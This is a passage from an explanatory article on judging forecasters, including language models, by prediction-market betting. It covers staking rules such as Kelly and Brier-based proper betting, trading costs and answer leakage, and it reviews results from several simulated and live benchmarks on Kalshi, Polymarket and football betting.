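| Expected score gap (Brier) | −0.0005 | +0.0400 | +0.0305 |
| Expected profit, flat dollar | −$0.04 | +$0.40 | −$0.36 on $20 |
| Contracts under the other rule | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Expected profit, other rule | −$0.0004 | +$0.08 | +$0.0724 on $0.39 |

The forecaster is more accurate than the market overall, yet loses 1.8% with flat stakes. The Brier score squares errors, so small ones count for little, but with flat stakes a full dollar is bet even when the error is small. When stakes are proportional to the forecaster's disagreement with the market, the same forecasts gain 18.6%.

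The second strategy is also much riskier than you might expect from 20 bets. More than half the money is on one market, and the other 19 bets together can't win or lose enough to turn an overall profit into a loss, or a loss into a profit. The strategy loses money whenever that market resolves No, which happens 30% of the time.

### Kelly stakes

The best-known rule for sizing bets is the Kelly criterion, which the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly published in 1956. It applies to someone who reinvests the winnings. Staking a fraction $f$ of the bankroll on Yes multiplies the bankroll by $1+f(1-q)/q$ if the bet wins and by $1-f$ if it loses. Kelly's rule picks the fraction that maximises the expected logarithm of the bankroll, judged by the forecaster's own probability:

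$$p\,\ln\!\left(1+f\,\frac{1-q}{q}\right)+(1-p)\,\ln(1-f).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$f=\frac{p-q}{1-q}\ \text{ on Yes if } p>q, \qquad f=\frac{q-p}{q}\ \text{ on No if } p<q.$$

With these stakes, the bankroll grows by a factor of $p/q$ if the event happens and $(1-p)/(1-q)$ if it doesn't. These are the same factors as in the test based on wealth. The expected growth per bet, in logarithms, is

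$$p^*\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p^*)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

This is also the expected difference between the logarithmic scores of the forecasts and the price, where the logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A Kelly bettor's money therefore grows in the long run if and only if the forecasts score better than the price.

Kelly stakes are sensitive to forecast errors because the formula uses the forecast as if it were the true probability. The table assumes a 50-cent contract with a true 55% chance of winning. The last column gives the median bankroll after 100 bets, starting from one dollar.

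| Forecast and rule | Share of bankroll staked | Growth per bet | Typical bankroll after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, Kelly | 10% | +0.50% | $1.65 |
| 60%, Kelly | 20% | −0.01% | $0.99 |
| 65%, Kelly | 30% | −1.62% | $0.20 |
| 65%, half of Kelly | 15% | +0.37% | $1.45 |

All four bettors bet on the underpriced side, so every bet has a positive expected profit. The one who stakes 30% of the bankroll ends with about $19 on average, but a few very large winners raise that average, and the typical bettor staking 30% loses four-fifths of the money. Many gamblers stake half the Kelly fraction or less to protect themselves from overconfident forecasts.

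### Stakes for different attitudes to risk

Yang and colleagues derive a family of rules that runs from Prophet Arena's all-or-nothing bet to Kelly's. Each market gets one dollar, which the bettor may split between Yes and No. The bettor values a payback of $w$ dollars at $w^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, or at $\ln w$ when $\gamma=1$, where $\gamma$ measures risk aversion from 0 to 1. The best share to put on Yes is then

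$$a=\frac{q^{\,1-1/\gamma}\,p^{\,1/\gamma}}{q^{\,1-1/\gamma}\,p^{\,1/\gamma}+(1-q)^{\,1-1/\gamma}\,(1-p)^{\,1/\gamma}}.$$

The Toronto FC bet has a forecast of 30% and a price of 11 cents. A bettor with no risk aversion puts the whole dollar on Yes. At $\gamma=0.5$, the bettor puts 60 cents on Yes and 40 cents on No, and collects \$5.43 if the outcome is Yes or \$0.45 if it is No. At $\gamma=1$, the bettor puts 30 cents on Yes and 70 cents on No, as in the test based on wealth.

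That last split ignores the price, but it is equivalent to the Kelly bet for a one-dollar bankroll. A Yes and a No contract together always pay one dollar, so most of the contracts cancel out. This leaves the same position as staking 21 cents on Yes and keeping 79 cents in cash.

The rules also differ in how the stake depends on the contract's price. The next table shows the stake under each rule when the forecast is 10 percentage points above the price.

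| Price and forecast | Flat stake | Kelly, one-dollar bankroll | $2(p-q)$ contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents, 20% | $1.00 | $0.11 | $0.02 |
| 50 cents, 60% | $1.00 | $0.20 | $0.10 |
| 80 cents, 90% | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.16 |

Relative to a flat dollar, both other rules shift money from long shots to favourites.

### Splitting profit into accuracy and disagreement

The rule of buying $2(p-q)$ contracts has an exact relation to the Brier score. Let $o$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A Yes contract bought at $q$ then earns $o-q$. The difference between the market's squared error and the forecaster's can be factored:

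$$(q-o)^2-(p-o)^2=(p-q)(2o-p-q).$$

Adding $(p-q)^2$ to both sides turns the last bracket into $2o-2q$, which gives

$$2(p-q)(o-q)=\bigl[(q-o)^2-(p-o)^2\bigr]+(p-q)^2.$$

The left side is the profit from buying $2(p-q)$ Yes contracts, or $2(q-p)$ No contracts when $p$ is below $q$. The bracket on the right is the score gap, which is positive when the forecast was closer to the outcome than the price was. The last term is the squared difference between the forecast and the price, which is never negative.

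Under the rule, the bettor buys 0.38 Yes contracts on Toronto for 4.2 cents. Toronto won, so the profit was 33.8 cents, the sum of a score gap of 0.302 and a squared disagreement of 0.036. If Toronto had lost, the score gap would have been −0.078 and the bettor would have lost 4.2 cents.

Because the identity holds for every outcome, it also holds for the total over any record. A forecaster who beat the price on the Brier score would therefore have made a profit with these stakes on the same markets, before costs. Even one who did worse than the price would have profited if the shortfall was smaller than the total squared disagreement.

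Disagreeing more with the price increases the last term, but that alone doesn't make a bet profitable. If the price is right, the expected score gap is exactly $-(p-q)^2$, so the two terms cancel and the expected profit is zero. The table applies the identity to the market with a price of 50 cents and a true probability of 60%.

| Forecast | Contracts bought | Expected score gap | Squared disagreement | Expected profit | Return on money staked |
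|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.10 No | −0.0125 | 0.0025 | −$0.01 | −20% |
| 0.60 | 0.20 Yes | +0.0100 | 0.0100 | +$0.02 | +20% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 Yes | −0.0800 | 0.1600 | +$0.08 | +20% |

Betting on the exaggerated forecast makes four times as much money as betting on the perfect one because the stakes are four times as large, but the return per dollar staked is the same.

### A guarantee for accurate forecasters

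Gu and colleagues extend this identity to events with any number of outcomes and to other ways of scoring forecasts. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting what they really believe. The Brier and logarithmic scores both qualify. Every such rule comes from a convex function $G$, and the matching bet, which they name proper betting, is

$$\nabla G(p)-\nabla G(q),$$

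where $p$ and $q$ now list the forecasts and prices for all the outcomes, and $\nabla$ takes the slope of $G$ with respect to each one. The result is the number of contracts to buy on each outcome, with a negative number meaning No contracts. For the Brier score it is $2(p-q)$ on each. For the logarithmic score it is $\ln p-\ln q$, which grows more slowly when the forecast is far above the price.

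Their first theorem splits the expected profit into three parts:

$$\text{expected profit}=\text{score gap}+\text{divergence}-\text{liquidity loss}.$$

The divergence generalises the squared disagreement. The liquidity loss is the extra amount the bettor pays because their own order moves the price. If the divergence is at least as large as the liquidity loss, proper betting has a positive expected profit whenever the forecaster's expected score is better than the market's.

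For a yes-or-no market and the Brier score, the liquidity condition is that the average price paid can be worse than the quoted price by at most half the difference between the quote and the forecast. If the quote is 40 cents and the forecast is 50%, the order has to fill at an average of 45 cents or less. The basic bet here is a fifth of a contract. Multiplying it by 10,000 also multiplies the score gap and the divergence by 10,000, but the liquidity loss grows faster because a large order uses up the best offers. The guarantee therefore holds only up to some size, which may be small in a thin market.

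In an older kind of prediction market, an automated market maker sells every contract and raises the price by formula as people buy. The liquidity loss for this bet in such a market exactly equals the divergence, so the expected profit is just the score gap. Kalshi and Polymarket match buyers and sellers instead, so a bettor who places a small order can keep most of the divergence.

A spread doesn't break the argument, but the forecaster then has to beat the less favourable price actually available on the chosen side.

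### Is any other rule as safe?

The second theorem shows that proper betting is the only rule with this guarantee, apart from rules that just scale its stakes up or down. Under any other rule, a forecaster who is more accurate than the market will still lose money on average for some combinations of forecast, price and truth.

One of Gu and colleagues' examples has three outcomes, priced at 10, 89 and 1 cents. The forecaster gives them 61%, 39% and 0%, and the true probabilities are 5%, 10% and 85%. Both the forecast and the prices are far off, but the forecast has the better Brier score. A bettor who buys only the outcome where the forecast most exceeds the price pays 10 cents for a contract worth 5. The Brier bet buys that contract too, but it also bets against the second outcome, whose contract costs 89 cents and is worth 10, and the Brier bet's expected profit is 72 cents.

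The uniqueness result adds little in a single yes-or-no market, where a bettor can only buy Yes, buy No or stay out. Every rule that picks the same side, including flat stakes, therefore has the same guarantee. The choice of rule matters when an event has three or more outcomes, or when the forecaster's advantage holds only on average over many markets, as in the 20-market example.

Another of the paper's examples is meant to show that Kelly stakes can fail an accurate forecaster. The prices are 80, 10 and 10 cents, the forecasts are 64%, 32% and 4%, and the true probabilities are 10%, 10% and 80%. The forecast beats the prices on the Brier score, but a Kelly bettor gets back only 72 cents per dollar on average. On the logarithmic score, however, the forecast is less accurate than the prices, because it gives the most likely outcome 4% and the market gives it 10%. Expected Kelly growth equals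 the forecaster's lead over the market on the logarithmic score, and positive expected growth implies a positive expected profit. A forecaster who beats the market on that score therefore can't lose money on average with Kelly stakes in a market without costs. The example shows that the Brier score is mismatched with Kelly betting, not that Kelly's rule has a general defect.

Gu and colleagues state that their theorem guarantees only a positive expected profit. It doesn't say how large that profit is, and other stakes could earn more. It also doesn't account for risk. The 20-market strategy satisfies the theorem but still loses money 30% of the time.

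### Results for 18 models

To test the theory, Gu and colleagues collected 94,453 forecasts from 18 models and prompt variants, each covering at least 600 resolved events on Kalshi and Polymarket. They simulated bets at the bid and ask prices available when each model made its forecast, and assumed that orders of any size would fill without moving the price. The reported returns equal the score gap plus the divergence, so they do not account for fees.

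The table shows seven of the 18 under Brier stakes. The score gap, the squared disagreement and the return are percentages of the money staked. Letters mark different prompts for the same model. The last column is the slope $b$ from the regression test described earlier. It equals the return divided by twice the squared disagreement.

| Forecaster | Score gap | Squared disagreement | Return | 95% interval for return | Slope $b$ |
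|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | 27.2 | +38.9 | +27.4 to +50.9 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | 16.7 | +29.0 | +16.7 to +42.7 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | 15.9 | +26.7 | +14.4 to +41.4 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | 32.2 | +16.8 | +2.3 to +33.3 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | −15.6 | 22.9 | +7.3 | −3.3 to +17.3 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | 64.8 | −0.2 | −7.8 to +7.3 | 0.00 |
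| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | 45.6 | −6.8 | −13.2 to −0.1 | −0.07 |

Five of the 18 had better Brier scores than the market, and all five made profits with confidence intervals above zero. GPT-5.5 (B) also made a profit with an interval above zero, although its Brier score was worse than the market's.

A forecaster makes money with these stakes if the slope $b$ is above 0, but beats the market's accuracy only if $b$ is above 0.5. Claude Fable 5's disagreements with the market were nearly the right size. GPT-5.5 (B)'s disagreements were in the right direction on average but about four times too large. Shrinking each one to 26% of its size would have left the relative stakes and the 16.8% return unchanged but made the score gap positive, at about +8.4% of the money staked. GPT-5.4 disagreed with the market far more and gained nothing from it.

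Gu and colleagues describe large divergence as a way for less accurate models to earn higher returns. The arithmetic is correct, but exaggerating every forecast can't raise a model's return, because the score gap falls by as much as the divergence rises.

The intervals for the top three models overlap heavily, so they don't establish an order among the three. The models also forecast different numbers of events, from 866 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1,140 for Claude Fable 5, so some of the differences in return may come from the events rather than the forecasts.

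### The same forecasts under other stakes

Gu and colleagues also applied other rules to each model's forecasts and resampled whole events to calculate paired intervals for the differences. The table shows how far Brier stakes beat four of these rules, in percentage points.

| Forecaster | Equal bets on every market | Only the largest disagreement in each event | Larger bets on smaller disagreements | Bets in proportion to $(p-q)/(1-q)$ |
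|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +30.3 | +30.1 | +39.2 | +24.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +26.8 | +48.3 | +33.6 | +16.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +22.4 | +39.9 | +28.5 | +15.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | +13.0 | +20.3 | +18.6 | +8.6 |

All the intervals for the first three models exclude zero. For GPT-5.5 (B), only the interval for the comparison with larger bets on smaller disagreements excludes zero, and only just, with a lower end of +0.1.

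This is good evidence that stake size matters a great deal for a forecaster who is more accurate than the market. It is much weaker evidence for using Brier stakes in general, because betting more on large disagreements with the market is profitable only if those disagreements are informative. Among the 13 models with negative score gaps, Brier stakes were measurably better than equal bets for only one, and measurably worse than the rule in the last column for two.

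The comparison with full Kelly staking is harder to interpret. Subtracting the published differences from the Brier returns shows that Kelly lost the entire bankroll for 17 of the 18 models and gained about 1,250% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gu and colleagues attribute the losses to overconfident forecasts, which lead to bets so large that a single loss can wipe out the bankroll.

The formula in the paper's appendix may have contributed. It sets the stake at $|p-q|/(1-q)$ of the bankroll for either side and allows borrowing if that exceeds 1. The correct fraction for a No bet is $(q-p)/q$, and a Kelly stake never exceeds the bankroll. With a price $q$ of 90 cents and a forecast $p$ of 80%, the correct stake on No is 11% of the bankroll, while the appendix's formula gives 100%. If the simulation used that formula for No contracts, it would have risked far too much on bets against favourites, and its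 results would be a poor test of Kelly's actual rule.

### Equal accuracy, different returns

Gu and colleagues also generated artificial forecasters for 27,516 real markets, giving them the same Brier score but different patterns of disagreement. Four of these beat the market by the same margin and returned between 37.7% and 48.8% under Brier stakes. When the four trailed the market by that margin, they lost between 30.4% and 76.8%. Brier stakes earned the most for every forecaster that beat the market, and logarithmic stakes lost the least for every one that trailed it.

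These are demonstrations more than predictions. To reach the required score, the artificial forecaster that mostly disagreed with the market by small amounts had to be on the winning side 99.9% of the time when it beat the market and about 7% of the time when it trailed, and no real model comes close to either rate.

Two bets from the same paper show how returns depend on whether stakes are set in contracts or dollars. In January 2026, Gemini 3 put the chance of more than two inches of rain in Dallas that month at 22%, when Yes cost 98 cents. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 put the chance that the quarterback Kirk Cousins would stay with Atlanta or retire at 3%, when Yes cost 78 cents. Both models bet on No and won. Each forecast was about 75 points below the Yes price, so the simulation bought about three-quarters of a No contract each time. A No contract cost 5 cents for Dallas and 83 cents for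 Cousins, so the simulation staked 4 cents on Dallas and gained 1,900%, but staked 62 cents on Cousins and gained 21%. If it had staked a dollar on each, the Dallas bet would have paid 20 dollars and dominated the average return.

Returns under different staking rules can't be compared. Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) earned 38.9% with Brier stakes, but the same forecasts earned only about 8.6% with equal bets on every market. Comparing the 38.9% with Prophet Arena's 2025 returns from equal bets, which were all losses, would make the improvement in forecasting look much larger than it was.

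Gu and colleagues' table of older models has this problem, because it reports each model's return under whichever proper rule gave it the best result. Claude Opus 4.6's gain of 17.5% comes from Brier stakes, while GPT-5.2's loss of 4.4% comes from logarithmic ones. Choosing the rule after seeing the results also inflates every model's reported return. A fair ranking would apply one rule, fixed in advance, to every forecaster on the same markets.

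## Do simulated profits survive real trading?

Gu and colleagues found that ten of 18 models made a profit in simulations where every order filled at the quoted price. A real bettor needs someone to take the other side of each trade, and large orders usually get worse prices than small ones.

Simulations on past prices tend to make four assumptions, all of which usually make the return look too high.

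- **The bettor trades at the last price.** A real buyer pays the lowest current offer, which is usually higher. The error is worst when the last trade is old, because a forecaster with fresh news then seems to disagree with a price that nobody is offering any more.
- **The quantity is unlimited.** The best offer may cover only a few contracts.
- **The bets don't affect the price.** Other traders may raise their offers when they see a large order, so later purchases cost more.
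- **The forecaster doesn't know the outcome.** A model may have learned the result in training, or find it in a search.

### One trade through an order book

Suppose a Yes contract last traded at 48 cents, and a forecaster who puts the probability at 56% wants to buy 200. In a simulation that uses the last price, the contracts cost $96. If the forecast is right, the expected payout is $112 and the expected profit is $16.

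The order book, which lists the standing offers, may hold only 50 contracts at 50 cents, 100 at 52 cents and 50 at 55 cents. The table shows the result if the forecaster buys all 200 and pays Kalshi's standard fee.

| Offer price | Contracts | Cost | Fee | Expected payout | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 50 | $25.00 | $0.88 | $28.00 | +$2.12 |
| 52 cents | 100 | $52.00 | $1.75 | $56.00 | +$2.25 |
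| 55 cents | 50 | $27.50 | $0.87 | $28.00 | −$0.37 |
| Total | 200 | $104.50 | $3.50 | $112.00 | +$4.00 |

Trading costs reduce the simulated profit by three-quarters. Paying the best offer instead of the last price accounts for $4.00 of the reduction, and fees account for $3.50. The other $4.50 is slippage, the extra cost of filling an order at progressively worse prices. The forecaster would do better to stop after 150 contracts, because the last 50 cost more than they are worth.

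### Orders that don't fill

A trader can avoid slippage by setting a maximum price, but then some orders never fill. In Gu and colleagues' live Kalshi pilot, only 236 of the agent's 396 orders filled.

Missed trades can turn a simulated profit into a loss if the profitable orders are the ones that go unfilled. Suppose a trader bids 50 cents for a contract that news will soon make worth either 60 or 46 cents, with equal probability. A simulation that fills every order shows an average gain of 3 cents per contract. But if other traders sell to this trader only after bad news, every contract the trader buys is worth 46 cents, a loss of 4 cents.

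*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested one group of models in live trading and another with pretend money. The exchanges often rejected the live models' orders because nobody was selling at the price they bid, while the simulated orders always filled. The best return in the study, a 6.02% gain by Gemini 3.1 Pro on Polymarket, came from the simulated group and covered only three days.

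### Knowing the answer in advance

The way test questions are selected can reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a researcher tests a model in 2025 using only questions that have resolved, this one can be included only if the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found similar flaws in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another.

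Knowing the answers to even a small share of the questions can turn a losing strategy into a profitable one. If a strategy gets back 97 cents per dollar on 50-cent contracts, knowing the answers to 3.8% of the questions raises its average return to 100.9 cents. The effect is larger for long shots, because a known winner bought at 10 cents pays back ten times the stake.

Search engines also leak information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and limited the results to before October 2024, they found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Even correctly dated pages can leak information, because today's search engines rank old pages using data on what later became important.

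A model's stated training cutoff isn't a reliable safeguard either, so Paleka and colleagues recommend treating its release date as the latest possible cutoff. In a simulated football season described below, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Burnley had lost 0–3 to Manchester City, but that it should rely on its statistical model instead. Forecasts recorded before the event avoid all these problems.

### Replaying real order books

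Arora and Malpani's *PredictionMarketBench*, in which random betting lost about 6 cents per contract, removes some of the unrealistic assumptions. It replays real Kalshi order books. A simulated order that accepts an existing offer gets the price and quantity available at that moment, and an order that waits joins the queue behind the orders already there. The simulator charges fees on every trade.

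With $1,000 for each of the four events, the small model GPT-4.1 nano lost $110.62 on 2,077 contracts. It lost about 5 cents per contract, slightly less than random betting did, but its total loss was larger because it traded much more. A rule that made no forecasts gained $66.68 by buying when a price fell well below its recent average and selling when it rose well above. But $64.10 of that came from one event, on the price of Bitcoin, so the result is little evidence that the rule works.

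A replay also can't show how other traders would have reacted to the simulated orders. Arora and Malpani list this as a limitation, along with the delay between deciding on a trade and placing it. Testing a strategy under all real market conditions at once requires trading with real money.

### Six models with $10,000 each

Zhang and colleagues gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and its own trading record, could search the web, and decided what to buy or sell. All six chose from the same 29 series of markets, and none could put more than 15% of its account into one market. From 9 February, they also had real money on Polymarket, where they could look for markets themselves.

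| Model | Kalshi return, 57 days | Kalshi trades | Polymarket return, four weeks | Polymarket trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | −0.09% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 (checkpoint) | −20.0% | 424 | −1.85% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | −0.42% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | −2.68% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | −1.81% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 0.00% | 0 |

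The returns are percentages of starting capital, not of the money staked, and the models made far fewer trades on Polymarket, where one made none. Their average loss of 1.1% there therefore doesn't show that they traded better than on Kalshi. Zhang and colleagues compare this loss with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks, but the Kalshi figure looks too large. The Kalshi accounts were already down 13.8% on average by 14 February and finished down 24.0%, so they lost only about 10% of starting capital in roughly the last three weeks.

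The number of trades greatly overstates the amount of evidence. Weather bets made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions, and the models often bet on the same temperatures. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February, but five days later its account fell 9% in a few hours when several related positions settled against it.

The paper doesn't give confidence intervals, but the effect of luck can be roughly estimated. If an account's daily returns had a standard deviation of 2%, luck would typically move it by about 15% over 57 days, so the individual losses would be between 1.1 and 2.0 standard errors below zero. The average loss of 24% is stronger evidence, at 2.1 standard errors below zero if the accounts' returns had a correlation of 0.5, and 3.9 if they were independent. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that models trading this way lost money for reasons other than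 luck. It doesn't establish which model was best, because the gap of about 15% between first and last is only one standard error if the correlation is 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues mainly blame inaccurate weather forecasts. Trading costs must have contributed too, because the models closed between 51% and 83% of their positions early, usually paying the spread and a fee twice.

### A $200 account that gained 80%

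The pilot by Gu and colleagues also used Gemini 3 Pro on Kalshi, but its balance grew from $200 to $360.67 in 26 days, a gain of 80.33%.

The model only estimated probabilities. A fixed rule turned each estimate into a target position, which was larger when the estimate was further from the market price. Every two hours, the program looked for markets due to close in 2 to 14 days and offered to buy at the current asking price. It cancelled unfilled orders at the next round. To limit fees, it didn't trade in a market again until the price had moved by at least 10 cents. It stopped trading three hours before an event resolved. It also avoided questions about whether someone would mention a particular word or topic, because models had done badly on them.

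One trade in April shows how the agent could find an advantage. The market was on whether the US president would sign any executive orders from 19 to 25 April, and a Yes contract cost 66 cents. Gemini's forecast was 31%, because a widely reported order dated from 18 April, one day too early to count. The agent bought No contracts at 37 cents. It sold some as their price rose and held the rest until the market resolved No, making a total profit of $19.23.

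The pilot's Sharpe ratio showed that the record is too short to separate skill from luck. The three best and three worst trades together also contributed about $112 of the $161 profit, and without them the gain falls from 80.33% to 24.2%. The lower figure isn't necessarily a better estimate of the true return, because a strategy that buys long shots depends on a few large wins, and removing them makes even a good strategy look worse.

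The pilot shows that an agent can make a profit after spreads and fees when its orders are small. The average filled order was about 11 contracts, and fees came to $26.31, or about 14% of the profit before fees. Someone trading with $20,000 would need orders a hundred times larger and would often use up the best offers.

The fixed staking rule may explain some of the difference between this result and Gemini 3 Pro's 30.5% loss in *Prediction Arena*, where the model chose its own trades. But the two trials also differed in their markets, dates and search tools, and luck could explain much of the gap.

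### Many bets on few outcomes

Simulations can generate many more bets than live trials, but they often don't provide much more evidence. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models estimate US economic statistics every hour before their release. After each estimate, the simulation bet a dollar on the range of values that contained it. GPT-5 made 1,423 bets before one GDP release. A single published number decided them all, so they are much closer to one independent result than to 1,423. The simulation also assumed that the bets would not move the price.

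*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) simulated the 2023–24 English Premier League football season. Each model received past results, player statistics and bookmakers' odds, and had to build a betting system and manage a bankroll over 120 match days. It had to place at least one bet each match day, but could stake as little as a penny. The odds included a margin of about 5.3%, so random bets would return about 95 pence per pound staked. Each model played the season five times.

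| Model | Average return on bankroll | Best run | Worst run | Average number of bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 202 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 360 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit. All the runs used the same matches, so repeating the season measures how much a model's strategy varies between runs, but not how much the results depended on luck in those matches.

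The accuracy of the forecasts gives better evidence. All five models had worse logarithmic scores than the market on the bets they placed, by 0.016 per bet for the top two and by 0.054 to 0.080 for the others. To apply the wealth test to these gaps, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets according to the market's probabilities, at odds set by a model's. If we treat the bets as separate, the gambler would finish an average run with about $6 against GPT-5.4, $25 against Claude Opus 4.6 and more than $100,000 against each of the other three. The usual threshold is $20. So there is overwhelming evidence that the bottom three models' probabilities were wrong, but little evidence that GPT-5.4's were.

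A human with two years' experience modelling football made 5.1% on 39 bets. By the bettor's own probabilities, the strategy had a 38% chance of losing money, so this one profit doesn't show that the season was beatable.

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four models to forecast all 104 matches about a day before kick-off, when the models could not already know the results. They also asked each model to stake up to $100 of pretend money on each match. The standard errors in the table are approximate because they assume equal stakes and use the average odds implied by each model's return and win rate.

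| Model | Bets | Money staked | Return on money staked | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 104 | $6,305 | +10.3% | 8% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 55 | $1,471 | +8.0% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $8,660 | +3.7% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $1,519 | −18.1% | 14% |

None of the four returns is more than about 1.3 standard errors from zero. The gap between Grok and Claude is only about 1.7 standard errors if their returns are independent. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have gained 10.0%, because favourites won more often than their odds implied. Grok bet against the favourite only five times, so its profit is not evidence of forecasting skill. None of the models had a better Brier score than the market.

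The four models agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, and their returns differed mainly because they used their forecasts differently. Claude bet against the favourite 58% of the time and tended to stake more when it was less confident. Ding and colleagues say that every model lost money betting against the market, but their table shows Grok gaining 33% on its five such bets.

The simulation may also overstate the models' returns, because it settled their bets at opening odds, mostly from one bookmaker. A model that searched the web a day before the match could learn about an injury and still bet at odds set before the news.

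### Separating forecasts from trading

Training a model to be right more often can reduce its profits. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from *The Losing Winner* (Jang, Kim and Zhang, 2025) in which training improved an agent's accuracy but worsened its trading returns. The most accurate agent returned −14.8%. Accuracy here means the share of correct guesses, regardless of the price paid. Someone who buys 95-cent contracts that win 94% of the time loses about 1% on average.

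Poor execution can also keep a good forecast from making a profit. Gu and colleagues cite Joshua Della Vedova's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* (2026) as evidence that forecasters who beat the market on average often fail to make a profit. The paper's subtitle, "Execution, Not Information", attributes profits to how people trade. This fits Akey and colleagues' finding that successful Polymarket traders tend to post offers and wait for others to accept them.

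Wang and colleagues applied five trading rules to the same recorded forecasts from their Polymarket agent, at the same prices, to isolate the effect of trading decisions.

| Rule | Trades | Money staked | Return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast above the price | 58 | $580 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| Same trades, stakes proportional to the disagreement | 58 | $580 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
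| $10 if the disagreement exceeds 5 points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| $10 on trades that pass the agent's risk checks | 42 | $420 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
| Same 42 trades, a quarter of the Kelly stake | 42 | $820 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

The risk checks removed trades with old prices, low confidence, too few contracts on offer or too much money already on the same event. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

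The table shows that trading rules can make a large difference, but it isn't strong evidence that the last rule is profitable. Wang and colleagues resampled individual trades, and the agent sometimes considered several contracts on the same oil or Bitcoin price, so the intervals may be too narrow. They also valued unresolved positions at market prices. Only 18 of the 44 trades the agent was ready to make match an actual purchase in the records. When Wang and colleagues added 90 trades from an earlier version of the agent and staked $10 on each, the return was 5.9%, with an interval from −4.5% to 16.1%.

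*KellyBench* describes a more basic failure of execution, in which one run of Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for calculating cautious Kelly stakes, never used it, and then accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. In a run by GPT-5.4, the model concluded that it couldn't beat the market and cut its stakes to pennies, which is the right decision for a bettor with no edge.

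### How much cost could newer models absorb?

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are newer than any model in these live trials. They gained 29.0% and 26.7% in Gu and colleagues' simulations, which account for the spread but not for fees or slippage.

Fees alone would not remove the profits. Kalshi's standard fee is always less than 7% of the stake, which would leave Claude Fable 5 with an average return of at least 22% and GPT-5.6 Sol with nearly 20%. Even the lower ends of their confidence intervals, 16.7% and 14.4%, would stay above zero.

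Slippage is harder to assess because it depends on the size of the bets. If fees took 3.5% of the stake, Claude Fable 5's estimated profit would disappear once purchase prices averaged about 25% above the quoted prices. In the order-book example, buying 200 contracts raised the average price to only 4.5% above the best offer, so small bets could remain profitable if the simulated advantage is real.

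But the best prices may be available for only a few contracts. In the Dallas rainfall market where Gemini 3's simulated bet gained 1,900%, the prices implied a higher probability of more than three inches of rain than of more than two, which is impossible. Gu and colleagues suggest that thin trading or slow updates can cause such errors. The simulated return doesn't show how many contracts a real trader could have bought at the 5-cent price.
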